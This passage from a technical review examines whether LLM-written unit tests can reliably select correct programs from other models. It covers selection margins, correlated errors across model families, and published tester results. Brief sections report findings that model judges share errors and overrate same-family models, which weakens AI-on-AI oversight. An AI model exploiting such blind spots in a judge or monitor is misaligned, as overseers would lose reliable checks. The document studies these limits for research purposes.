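The factor N − 1 allows for the possibility that any of the wrong candidates comes out ahead, and its effect is modest. If fifteen of sixteen candidates are wrong and each has a margin of 0.44 against the correct one, the Hoeffding guarantee requires 60 tests instead of 32. A single wrong program that is very hard to catch matters more, because the number of tests required depends on the smallest margin in the set.

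### When an average margin misleads

Both guarantees assume that the tests are independent. Tests sampled separately from the same problem statement are independent only in the narrow sense that no test affects another. If the tester misreads the statement, most of its tests will contain the same mistake, and sampling more tests won't average it out.

In the model, this means p_u varies from problem to problem. Suppose a tester understands 80% of problems and gets 90% of its tests on them right, but misreads the other 20% and gets only 5% right there. Its average accuracy is still 73%. Suppose also that the missed-bug rate is 36.5% on both groups, but the shared-error rate is 9.1% on the first and 60% on the second, because the coder often misreads those problems in the same way. The margin is then 0.56 on the first group and −0.54 on the second, with an average of 0.34 across all problems.

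No number of tests can give 95% reliability here, although putting 0.34 into the Hoeffding formula suggests that about 51 would be enough. As tests are added, the tester approaches perfect selection on 80% of the problems and near-certain failure on the rest. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether a tester is safe to use, because the tester and the coder may go wrong on the same problems.

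Tests can also be redundant when they are all correct. Ma and colleagues studied this with randomly generated inputs whose outputs came from a reference solution. They estimate the number of independent tests that n correlated ones are worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' success at catching a bug. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and stops there. If each test catches a bug 30% of the time and ρ is 0.2, an unlimited supply is worth only five independent tests, which would catch the bug about 83% of the time. In the experiments, the share of wrong programs caught did level off below 100%.

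UTRL's tester writes a whole list of tests in one answer, which adds another source of dependence because each test can influence the next. This may make the tests more varied, but a misreading in one test can also carry over to later ones.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that tests may be dependent and suggest using an effective number of tests in their bound. They also found that selection improves as tests are added. With 32 candidate programs per problem on LiveCodeBench, the 7B TCS model's accuracy rose from 48.8% with one test per program to 49.4% with two and 50.5% with four. These steady gains are consistent with a margin that is positive on average. But going from 32 tests to 128 added less than two percentage points, so most of the remaining failures must have a cause other than too few tests. On some problems no candidate is correct, and on others the margin may be close to zero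 or negative.

In another comparison, Xu and colleagues kept the tester and coder fixed and changed the problems. They used CodeRM-8B, the tester from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, to select programs from the 7B TCS model. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 37.0% for a single program to 41.7%. On TACO, it fell from 24.1% to 23.7%. A drop that small could be chance, but the tester clearly didn't help there.

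The model also assumes that every correct program passes every correct test. Chen and colleagues state this assumption in *B4*, and the TCS proof also relies on it. It fails when a problem has several valid outputs. Suppose a program must print any two numbers from a list that add up to 10, and the list is 1 9 4 6. A test may expect 1 and 9, and a correct program that prints 4 and 6 will fail it. The test then favours programs that choose the same answer as the tester. These could include wrong programs, and may well include more programs from the tester's own model family. More tests of this kind would strengthen the preference. The remedy is to replace the single expected output with a checker that accepts any valid answer.

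### How often do models make the same mistakes?

A wrong program passes a wrong test only if it fails on the input that the tester got wrong and prints the wrong output that the test expects. The shared-error rate is the probability of that failure times the probability that a failing program prints the expected wrong output. In CURE's measurements, wrong programs failed 63.5% of correct tests. If they failed just as often on the inputs that the tester got wrong, a shared-error rate of 9.1% would mean that they printed the tester's wrong output in about 14% of those failures.

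A negative margin is therefore harder to reach than the example may suggest. Suppose a wrong program fails equally often on the inputs the tester gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. Then any tester with more than 50% accuracy has a positive margin, even if the program prints the tester's wrong output whenever both are wrong. To get the negative margin in the last row of the table, the program must fail on 20% of the inputs the tester gets right and at least 60% of those it gets wrong. So the margin depends on whether the models' mistakes fall on the same inputs, as well as whether their wrong answers match.

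Most of the evidence on matching answers comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% by chance. There, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. Both effects are small next to the agreement that remains between unrelated models, so switching to another model family removes only part of this agreement on wrong answers.

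Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

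These shared errors affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key, much as a tester does when it states an expected output. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

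Except in yes/no problems, programs usually have many possible wrong outputs, so two models are less likely to give the same wrong output than to choose the same wrong option out of four. The multiple-choice figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for most code. They also provide little information about which inputs cause the failures.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from twelve models for 224 contest problems and compared which tests each pair of programs failed. They dropped six problems that allowed several valid outputs. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share about 1.2 failures on average. For 66% of the actual pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than chance would predict. The overlap was even larger on edge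 cases, such as the biggest allowed input, and was larger for programs from the same model than for programs from different models.

Clustering of this kind can make a margin negative. If the same edge cases are hard for a tester, it will either state wrong outputs for them, which raises the shared-error rate, or avoid them, which raises the missed-bug rate. Nogueira and colleagues didn't study testers, though, and didn't check whether programs that failed the same test printed the same wrong output. Many of the shared failures were programs that ran out of time or memory, and such programs can't match a wrong expected output.

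Slow programs cause a different difficulty. In one problem, many of the programs used a method whose running time grows with the size of the input, although a direct calculation was available, and they failed only on very large inputs. A tester that chooses inputs small enough to work through by hand can't distinguish these programs from correct ones, because both pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. The margin between them stays at zero however many small tests are added.

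Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, the opposite of the trend in the multiple-choice studies. They suggest that weaker models repeat the same simple errors, which stronger ones avoid. They didn't test the largest frontier systems, where the trend could reverse.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide some evidence on those systems, though from a different task. They asked models which of two responses was better and measured how correlated the models' errors were. Frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families provided only about as much information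 as two independent ones.

If the low correlation between large and small models holds for code, the shared-error rate should stay low when a small tester is paired with a much stronger coder. The missed-bug rate is still likely to rise, because a strong coder's remaining bugs are harder to catch. The tester would then fail to separate correct programs from wrong ones more often than it would prefer the wrong ones.

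## Does a reused tester pick better programs from other models?

In most published experiments, a reused tester picks a correct program more often than random choice does, and it often outperforms the coder's own tests too. Neither comparison shows that co-training caused the improvement, because a capable model can write useful tests without special training. The most informative experiments therefore repeat the selection with the tester from before co-training, but only some of the papers do this.

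(Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are the percentage of problems for which the selected program passes all the ground-truth tests, and gains are in percentage points.)

### Programs from GPT models

Wang and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments with CURE's Qwen3-4B tester, which they released as ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. They sampled sixteen programs per problem from GPT-4o-mini and from GPT-4.1-mini. They then selected programs using either the reused tester's tests or tests that the GPT model wrote itself, and compared the results. In the table, MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and most of the other problems come from programming contests.

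| Coder | How the program was chosen | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single program | 46.3 | 80.1 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its own tests | 55.4 | 81.5 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CURE's tester | 58.6 | 86.1 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 21.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Single program | 65.4 | 88.4 | 68.1 | 51.3 | 22.8 | 59.2 |
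| GPT-4.1-mini | Its own tests | 69.5 | 88.2 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 34.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | CURE's tester | 74.2 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 35.1 | 66.2 |

The reused tester picked better programs than the coder's own tests did on all five benchmarks, by an average of 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gained less from its own tests (4.0 points) than from switching to the reused tester. GPT-4.1-mini gained 7.0 points in total over a single program, and 5.2 of those came from its own tests. More than half of the other 1.8 points came from LiveBench, and the reused tester's average advantage on the other four benchmarks was 1.1 points.

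Wang and colleagues ran each best-of-N evaluation only once, because of the computation it takes, and report no error bars. The resulting uncertainty matters little for GPT-4o-mini, where the advantage on CodeForces is about 38 problems out of 500. For GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage on LiveCodeBench is only about four problems out of 511. Suppose the two sets of tests led to different results on only twenty problems, and the reused tester won twelve and lost eight. Twenty coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Still, the reused tester won on all five benchmarks, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two sets of tests were equally good. It probably helps GPT-4.1-mini, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

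On LiveCodeBench, the reused tester also lowers the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini, from 1.2 cents per problem with the model's own tests to 0.56 cents. These figures include only the charges for calling the GPT models, so they leave out the computation needed to run the reused tester. With that tester, the reported cost is always about sixteen times that of a single program, which matches the cost of generating the sixteen programs alone.

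The advantage may not come entirely from CURE's training. Qwen3-4B reasons at length before it answers, unlike either GPT model, so it might write better tests than GPT-4o-mini even without that training. Wang and colleagues address this by also plotting results for the untrained Qwen3-4B as a tester, with 2 to 16 programs and 1 to 16 tests per problem. They report that the trained tester is consistently better, but they show the comparison only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much of the 5.5 points the untrained model would have gained.

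It may have gained much of it, judging by how well each CURE model selects among its own programs. The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results averaged over the same five benchmarks. "Gain from selection" is the accuracy of best-of-16 selection minus the accuracy of a single program.

| Model | Test accuracy before training | Test accuracy after | Gain from selection before training | Gain from selection after |
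|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 | 60.0 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 | 82.9 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 | 78.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Training made all three models much more accurate testers. But for Qwen3-4B, which Wang and colleagues later reused, the gain from selection hardly changed. One likely reason is that sixteen tests at 52% accuracy already include about eight correct ones, and a wrong test that every program fails doesn't affect the ranking. The coder also changed during training, so the last two columns don't isolate the tester's effect, although Qwen3-4B's single-program accuracy rose only from 63.4% to 64.9%.

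Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TCS-7B, the larger of their two trained models. They sampled eight programs per LiveCodeBench problem from strong outside models, including closed-source ones. Selecting programs with TCS-7B's tests gave better results than selecting them with the outside models' own tests. TCS-7B reads each candidate before writing a test for it, so the result shows that white-box testers can also work on unfamiliar programs, at least on average. But as with the GPT comparison, the result doesn't show what the later training added, because TCS-7B started from a model that already reasoned at length.

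### The same tester before and after training

Lee and colleagues make the comparison that is missing from the GPT results. They sampled 32 programs per problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 945 contest problems from TACO, which have an average of about 202 ground-truth tests each. They then let many testers choose among the same two coders' programs. UTRL had trained its main tester, a Qwen3-4B, only against another Qwen3-4B. These are the results in the March 2026 version of the paper:

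| Tester | Programs from Qwen3-8B | Programs from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (single program) | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training on ground-truth tests | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

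(The first row comes from subtracting the printed gains from the accuracies. The last row is slightly uncertain, because a companion table in the paper gives 21.0 and 24.4 for the same selection.)

UTRL's training clearly improved the tester here. On programs from Qwen3-8B, selecting with the trained Qwen3-4B solved 5.1 percentage points more of the 945 problems than selecting with the untrained one, a net gain of about 48 problems. On programs from Qwen3-14B, the gain was 3.9 points, or about 37 problems. The ground-truth tests in the last row find a correct program whenever there is one, so their score is the upper limit for any selection method. The untrained tester closed 15% to 20% of the gap between the single-program score and that limit, and the trained one closed about half.

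Lee and colleagues give no error bars either, but one result in their table suggests how much the scores may vary. The untrained Qwen3-14B did 1.8 points worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B at choosing among Qwen3-14B's programs. A larger model should write better tests, so either its tests share mistakes with its own programs or differences of this size can arise by chance. The gains from UTRL are well above 1.8 points, but UTRL's two testers differ by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which may be due to chance.

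Supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, helped the same Qwen3-4B much less. The version in the table learned from lists of twelve ground-truth tests, without reasoning to explain them. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling eight sets of tests per problem from the untrained tester, keeping the set with the highest discrimination reward, and training the tester to imitate it. On Qwen3-8B's programs, the resulting tester reached 9.9%, almost the same as the untrained tester.

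UTRL also improved a tester from another model family, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When picking among programs from Qwen3-8B, the tester reached 7.7% before training, which is no better than taking a single program, and 11.9% after 50 steps of UTRL.

### How much the coder's mistakes contribute

Those gains come from reinforcement learning with a reference solution, and only part of that training involves a coder. Lee and colleagues' experiments with different reward weights, described earlier, help separate the parts, because the coder's programs have no influence on a tester that earns reward only for correct tests. On programs from Qwen3-8B, the different versions did as follows:

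| Qwen3-4B tester | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.8 | |
| 50 steps, reward for correct tests only | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 steps, reward for correct tests and for catching wrong programs | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Full training, including the round against the improved coder | 14.9 | 1.1 |

About two-thirds of the total gain therefore required no coder. Exposure to the coder's mistakes added 0.7 points, or about seven problems. The last round added another 1.1 points, but it also more than quadrupled the length of the tester's training, so the improved coder may account for only part of this gain. Both of these later gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

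For programs from an untrained Qwen3-4B, the coder used in the tester's 50 training steps, the reward for catching wrong programs added 1.3 points instead of 0.7. This would fit with the tester learning to choose inputs that suit the coder it trained with, and only part of that skill carrying over to a new coder. But the two gains differ by only about six problems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

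Xu and colleagues also trained a tester without teaching it to code. It started from the same 1.5B model as TCS-1.5B but was not trained with that coder. When used to choose among TCS-1.5B's programs, it raised accuracy on TACO from 12.3% to 18.8%, compared with 20.5% using TCS-1.5B's own tests. On LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 25.9%, compared with 27.5% using TCS-1.5B's own tests. On both benchmarks, the separate tester achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain from TCS-1.5B's own tests.

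The separate tester did learn from wrong programs, which came from its own attempts at the problems. A third possible explanation for the remaining fifth is that TCS-1.5B's tests more closely match the bugs in its own programs. That match would not help someone who wants to reuse a TCS tester on another model.

### When the untrained tester does most of the work

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from CURE's) paired both versions of their coder with both versions of their tester. The scores without selection match those of the 3B models. The table gives the average score over HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add ground-truth tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and BigCodeBench, which has more practical problems that use software libraries.

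| Coder | No selection | Untrained tester | Trained tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.84 | 65.13 | 65.82 |
| Trained | 66.15 | 67.45 | 67.81 |

The untrained tester raised the untrained coder's score by 4.29 points, and the trained tester added another 0.69. For the trained coder, the gains were 1.30 and 0.36. The untrained tester therefore accounted for 86% of the untrained coder's total improvement and 78% of the trained coder's.

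These small additions amount to very few problems. With each coder's programs, the trained tester picked a correct program for one more problem than the untrained tester did on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, and for one more on MBPP+, which has 378. Most of the 0.69 points comes from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems. There, the trained tester picked a correct program for about 13 more problems with the untrained coder's programs and about two more with the trained coder's.

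Wang and colleagues conclude that the untrained tester "cannot fully exploit" the trained coder's potential. The figures support this, but only slightly. The trained tester's advantage was smaller on the trained coder's programs, when it should have been larger if training mainly helped the tester catch a better coder's subtler bugs. However, the trained coder also left less room for improvement.

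The crossed table is only a mild test of reuse, because both coders and both testers descend from the same checkpoint. But it shows most clearly why the comparison should include the untrained tester. Without that middle column, a reader of the first row would credit the trained tester with a gain of almost five points.

Training may have added so much more in UTRL for several reasons. TACO's problems are hard, and the untrained testers achieved little there, so training had more to improve. UTRL's reward also covers the whole set of tests, which is what pass counting uses, and most of its tester's tests were correct by the end of training. In Code-A1, training raised the share of the 3B tester's tests that stated the right output from 21% to only 31%, which may be too small a change to make much difference to a pass count.

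### Testers trained without a coder

Testers can transfer to other models without co-training. Ma and colleagues published one such tester, CodeRM-8B, in January 2025. It is a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model given supervised training on example tests written by the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

CodeRM-8B still improved selection for several coders. On HumanEval+, its gains over a single program ranged from 18.4 points for Llama3-8B to 3.4 points for GPT-4o-mini. CodeRM-8B and GPT-4o-mini were built by different companies, as were the tester and coder in CURE's experiment. The sizes of the gains in the two experiments can't be compared, because the benchmarks differ and a strong coder has little room to improve on HumanEval+. But CodeRM-8B's result shows that a tester doesn't have to be co-trained to improve selection for another company's model.

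Lee and colleagues compared this recipe with UTRL more directly. They reproduced it with Qwen3-4B as the student and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. The resulting tester selected programs less well than the one trained to imitate ground-truth tests, which was itself worse than UTRL's. They suspect that the teacher's tests were worse at exposing bugs. Because the student and the training problems were the same, this is better evidence that reinforcement learning beats imitation than a comparison between two published models would be. But the results with different rewards show that most of the advantage may have little to do with the coder.

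Li and colleagues compared ATGen with UTGen, an earlier tester that also learned by supervised training. On problems from the APPS collection, selecting programs with ten tests solved 35.0% of problems when ATGen wrote the tests and 30.7% when UTGen did. Human-written tests, which Li and colleagues treat as the upper limit, reached 38.3%. These percentages would fit a set of 300 problems, in which case selection with ATGen solved 13 more problems than selection with UTGen and 10 fewer than selection with human-written tests.

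ATGen's results did not improve with more than ten tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which encourages a single test that exposes the bug instead of a varied set. This saves computation when that test exposes the bug, but a new code model may make different mistakes, which more tests of the same kind won't find.

ATGen's training also differs from UTGen's in more than one way, and the adversarial search contributed only a small part of ATGen's improvement at catching bugs. ATGen's advantage at picking better programs therefore can't be credited to that search alone.

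### Published testers in other groups' experiments

Authors who reuse their own tester can choose the coders, prompts and benchmarks, so it helps to see how a published tester does when another group runs it, though that group usually has a competing method to promote. Xu and colleagues ran CodeRM-8B, and Lee and colleagues ran CURE's 7B tester. Neither did as well as the tester of the group that ran it.

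CodeRM-8B helped pick better programs from TCS-7B on LiveCodeBench but not on TACO. TCS-7B's own tests did better than CodeRM-8B's on the same programs, by 7.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 11.7 on TACO.

CodeRM-8B's tests also did not improve results on TACO when Xu and colleagues first discarded every program that failed a public test. With sixteen programs per problem, the public test alone gave 36.3%. Adding CodeRM-8B's tests gave 35.9%, and adding TCS-7B's gave 39.4%.

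Xu and colleagues offer three explanations. CodeRM-8B started from a weaker model, it learned by imitation, and it never trained on the mistakes of the coder it was judging. Their experiment changes all three at once. The third explanation matters most for reuse because it would apply to any tester judging a new coder. But their 1.5B comparison suggests that it isn't the main one, because a tester that had never trained with the coder still achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain.

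Lee and colleagues tested ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, the version of CURE's tester that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They followed CURE's procedure, with CURE's prompt and sixteen separately written tests per problem. On the same TACO problems as before, it reached 9.7% on programs from Qwen3-8B and 12.7% on programs from Qwen3-14B. These scores are 1.7 and 2.0 points higher than with a single program, but slightly lower than the untrained Qwen3-4B's.

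To compare the two methods, Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with UTRL on CURE's 4,500 CodeContests problems. That tester reached 14.1% and 15.9%. It trained for only 100 steps, fewer than CURE's tester, and had only the first round of training, so longer training against a coder doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage may come from UTRL's reward for whole sets of tests or from its reference solutions, which CURE doesn't use.

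The TACO results lack a row for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they can't show whether CURE's training helped. Lee and colleagues' results on the 511 LiveCodeBench problems do include one:

| Tester | Programs from Qwen3-4B | Programs from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CURE | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UTRL | 54.4 | 52.4 |
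| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 59.9 | 59.3 |

CURE's training carried over to these coders, with gains of 3.6 and 3.7 points over the untrained model. This is probably the best evidence that the published CURE tester learned something useful for programs other than its own, since a rival group ran the comparison and included the untrained model. However, the result is for the 7B tester, not the 4B one that chose among the GPT models' programs.

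Lee and colleagues also report results on TACO with GPT-4o as the coder. CURE's 7B tester reached 13.8%, the same as GPT-4o's own tests, while UTRL's Qwen3-4B tester reached 16.9% and GPT-4.1's tests 15.6%. If these scores are right, UTRL's tester works well on a coder from another company, but the table has errors. The score for a single GPT-4o program should be the same in every row, yet the printed gains imply values from 6.0% to 12.4%. The rows for the untrained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also exactly repeat results for other coders in the main table. The ranking of the trained testers may still be right, but there is no reliable figure for how much UTRL's training improved results on GPT-4o's programs.

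In the LiveCodeBench table, the choice of starting model matters at least as much as the training. An untrained Qwen3-4B selected programs better than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with either method. Qwen3-4B was probably also working without its long reasoning, since in CURE's experiments it solved 74.5% of these same 511 problems with a single program, far more than it solved here even with the best tester choosing among 32. Someone who needs a tester for a new coder may therefore gain more from a newer general model than from an older co-trained one, and the untrained newer model is the first thing to compare a published tester with.

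## Were those other models stronger than the tester, or from other model families?

The two GPT models in CURE's experiments came from another family, but neither was a stronger coder than the tester. In the few published pairings that clearly involve a stronger coder, the tester either came from the same family as the coder or was not co-trained.

### The tester in the GPT experiments

CURE's tester is a small open model that can also write programs. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms the three commercial GPT models it supervised on each of the same five benchmarks. With one program per problem, it solves an average of 64.9% of problems, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 46.8% for GPT-4o and 44.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the coder that Wang and colleagues trained with this tester's rewards, solves only 35.8%.

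This table compares the best GPT result with what the tester can do alone:

| Who wrote the programs | How the program was chosen | LiveBench | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Best of 16, using the tester's tests | 74.2 | 89.6 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 35.1 | 66.2 |
| CURE's tester | Single program | 74.6 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 30.9 | 64.9 |
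| CURE's tester | Best of 16, using its own tests | 82.0 | 91.1 | 80.6 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 70.8 |

Using sixteen of the tester's tests to choose among sixteen GPT-4.1-mini programs scores only 1.3 points higher than taking one program from the tester, and almost all of that gain comes from CodeContests and CodeForces. Choosing among sixteen of the tester's own programs instead gives better results on all five benchmarks. Even the untrained Qwen3-4B reaches 69.0% with its own programs and tests. Someone who only wants correct programs would therefore do better without GPT-4.1-mini.

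The same applies to GPT-4o-mini. With the tester's help it scores 53.8%, which Wang and colleagues point out is 7.0 points above a single program from GPT-4o. But it is also 11.1 points below a single program from the tester.

Wang and colleagues chose GPT coders to separate the value of the tests from the tester's own coding ability, and the tests did help. The result is still useful, but it shows a model that is better at coding helping to choose among a weaker model's attempts, which is much less surprising than the reverse.

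### Can writing a test be easier than solving the problem?

Wang and colleagues argue that stating one output is easier than writing the whole program. If so, a tester doesn't have to be the better programmer. Results from their 14B model support this. On CodeForces, it solves 12.1% of problems with a single program, but 82.3% of its tests have the right output. Using those tests to choose among sixteen of its own programs raises its accuracy to 25.9%. Its tests can therefore identify correct solutions to some problems that the model usually fails to solve.

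The gap between 12.1% and 82.3% exists partly because the tester picks its own inputs and can keep them simple. The advantage also disappears on easy problems such as MBPP's short exercises, where the 4B tester solves 89.5% of problems but only 83.3% of its tests are correct.

A tester may also be worth using because it is cheap. On LiveCodeBench, generating sixteen programs and their tests with GPT-4.1-mini costs 3.19 cents per problem. Using CURE's tester instead reduces the GPT charges to 0.96 cents, but that excludes the cost of running the tester, which writes about 45,000 tokens for sixteen tests. The switch saves money if those tokens cost less than about 50 cents per million. For GPT-4o-mini, whose own tests cost less, the tester's tokens must cost less than about 14 cents per million.

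But the tester's programs may not take many tokens either. Xu and colleagues found that a test from their TCS models takes 22% to 34% as many tokens as a program. If CURE's tester is similar, sixteen tests take about as many tokens as four or five of its programs. One program would then take about a quarter as many tokens as the sixteen tests and do almost as well as the full pairing with GPT-4.1-mini. The tester makes more economic sense when someone already has programs from GPT-4.1-mini or has to use that model for another reason.

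### Pairings with a stronger coder

Other experiments come closer to having a weak tester judge a strong coder. The next table shows the percentage of problems each model solves with a single program, then the percentage the coder solves when the tester chooses among its programs.

| Tester | Coder | Benchmark | Tester alone | Coder alone | Coder with the tester's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
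| CURE, 4B | GPT-4o-mini | Average of five | 64.9 | 44.3 | 53.8 |
| CURE, 4B | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of five | 64.9 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| UTRL, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | TACO | 7–8 before training | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| UTRL, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | TACO | 7–8 before training | 10.7 | 17.3 |
| 1.5B tester trained only to write tests | TCS-1.5B | TACO | 7.9 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| 1.5B tester trained only to write tests | TCS-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 16.0 | 20.6 | 25.9 |
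| CodeRM-8B | GPT-3.5 | HumanEval+ | about 54 | 67.8 | 78.0 |
| CodeRM-8B | Llama3-70B | HumanEval+ | about 54 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| CodeRM-8B | GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | about 54 | 83.0 | 86.4 |

The 1.5B tester gives the most direct comparison, because Xu and colleagues report coding scores for both models after training. The tester scores lower than the coder on both benchmarks, yet its tests improve the coder's results by more than five points. On TACO, the pair solves 18.8% of problems, while the tester solves 15.4% when it chooses among its own programs. Using the stronger coder therefore improves on the tester's own result, which using GPT-4.1-mini did not do in CURE's experiment. However, both models were trained from the same starting point, their coding scores are only about five points apart, and TCS-1.5B does better with its own tests (20.5%).

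Lee and colleagues report a coding score for UTRL's trained coder but not for its trained tester. The tester started as Qwen3-4B, which solves about 7% to 8% of the TACO problems when it writes one program for each. That makes it about as strong as Qwen3-8B and weaker than Qwen3-14B. Learning to write tests may also have improved the tester's coding, since the TACO score of Xu and colleagues' 1.5B model rose from 5.6% to 7.9% with no training in writing programs. A similar gain would still leave UTRL's tester slightly behind Qwen3-14B.

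Qwen3-14B is therefore probably the best example of a co-trained tester helping a coder stronger than itself. Its programs reach 17.3% when UTRL's tests choose among them, but only 11.6% when its own tests do. The same UTRL tester reaches 14.5% with programs from an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the stronger coder also contributes to the 17.3%. The gain over a single program is about as large for Qwen3-14B (6.6 points) as for Qwen3-8B (6.9 points), although the two models are close in strength.

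Here too, using the co-trained coder alone would take less compute. UTRL's Qwen3-4B coder solves 15.3% of the problems with a single program. That is slightly more than the tester achieves by choosing among 32 programs from Qwen3-8B, and only two points less than it achieves with Qwen3-14B.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, CURE's 7B tester may also have judged coders stronger than itself. It solves 31.2% of the 511 LiveCodeBench problems with a single program and 42.7% when it uses its tests to choose among sixteen of its own programs. Qwen3-4B's programs reached 48.2% when chosen with the same tests, but they scored higher when chosen with tests written by the untrained Qwen3-4B itself. A weak tester can improve on random choice and still do worse than the stronger coder's own tests.

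The table's largest gaps are for CodeRM-8B, the tester that Ma and colleagues trained on examples instead of alongside a coder. They don't report how well it writes programs, so the table uses the 53.6% scored by the closely related Llama3-8B. GPT-4o-mini scores about 29 points higher, and CodeRM-8B's tests still raise its accuracy by 3.4 points. On MBPP+, the tests raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.6% to 75.2%, while Llama3-8B scores 49.2%. A model that is weak at coding can therefore write useful tests for much stronger models, at least on short exercises. On TACO's harder problems, CodeRM-8B's tests did not help TCS-7B.

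The benefit shrinks as the coder gets stronger. On HumanEval+, selection with CodeRM-8B removes about 40% of Llama3-8B's failures and 32% of GPT-3.5's, but only about 20% of Llama3-70B's and GPT-4o-mini's. A weak tester is one possible reason, but the stronger coder also gained less when Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o as the tester. Generating more tests then improved Llama3-8B's results by 11 points and Llama3-70B's by 5. Some of a strong coder's failures are also on problems where none of its programs is correct, and no tester can fix those.

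The outside models that Xu and colleagues paired with TCS-7B may include the strongest coders of all. TCS-7B solves 37.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems in that evaluation with a single program, so some of these models were probably better coders than it. If so, these pairings are the best evidence that a co-trained tester can help a stronger model from another family. But TCS-7B is a white-box tester, and a black-box tester might not do as well.

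### Which families have been crossed

Most co-trained testers are derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, and most of the coders from other companies are GPT models. The table lists the pairings in which a tester judged a coder other than its training partner, and includes CodeRM-8B for comparison.

| Tester | Built on | Coders from the same developer | Coders from other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
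| CURE | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (as a training reward); Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o |
| UTRL | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | GPT-4o |
| UTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | Qwen3-4B and 8B |
| TCS | Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | None | Strong outside models, some closed-source |
| CodeRM-8B (no co-training) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama3-8B and 70B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, TCS-7B |

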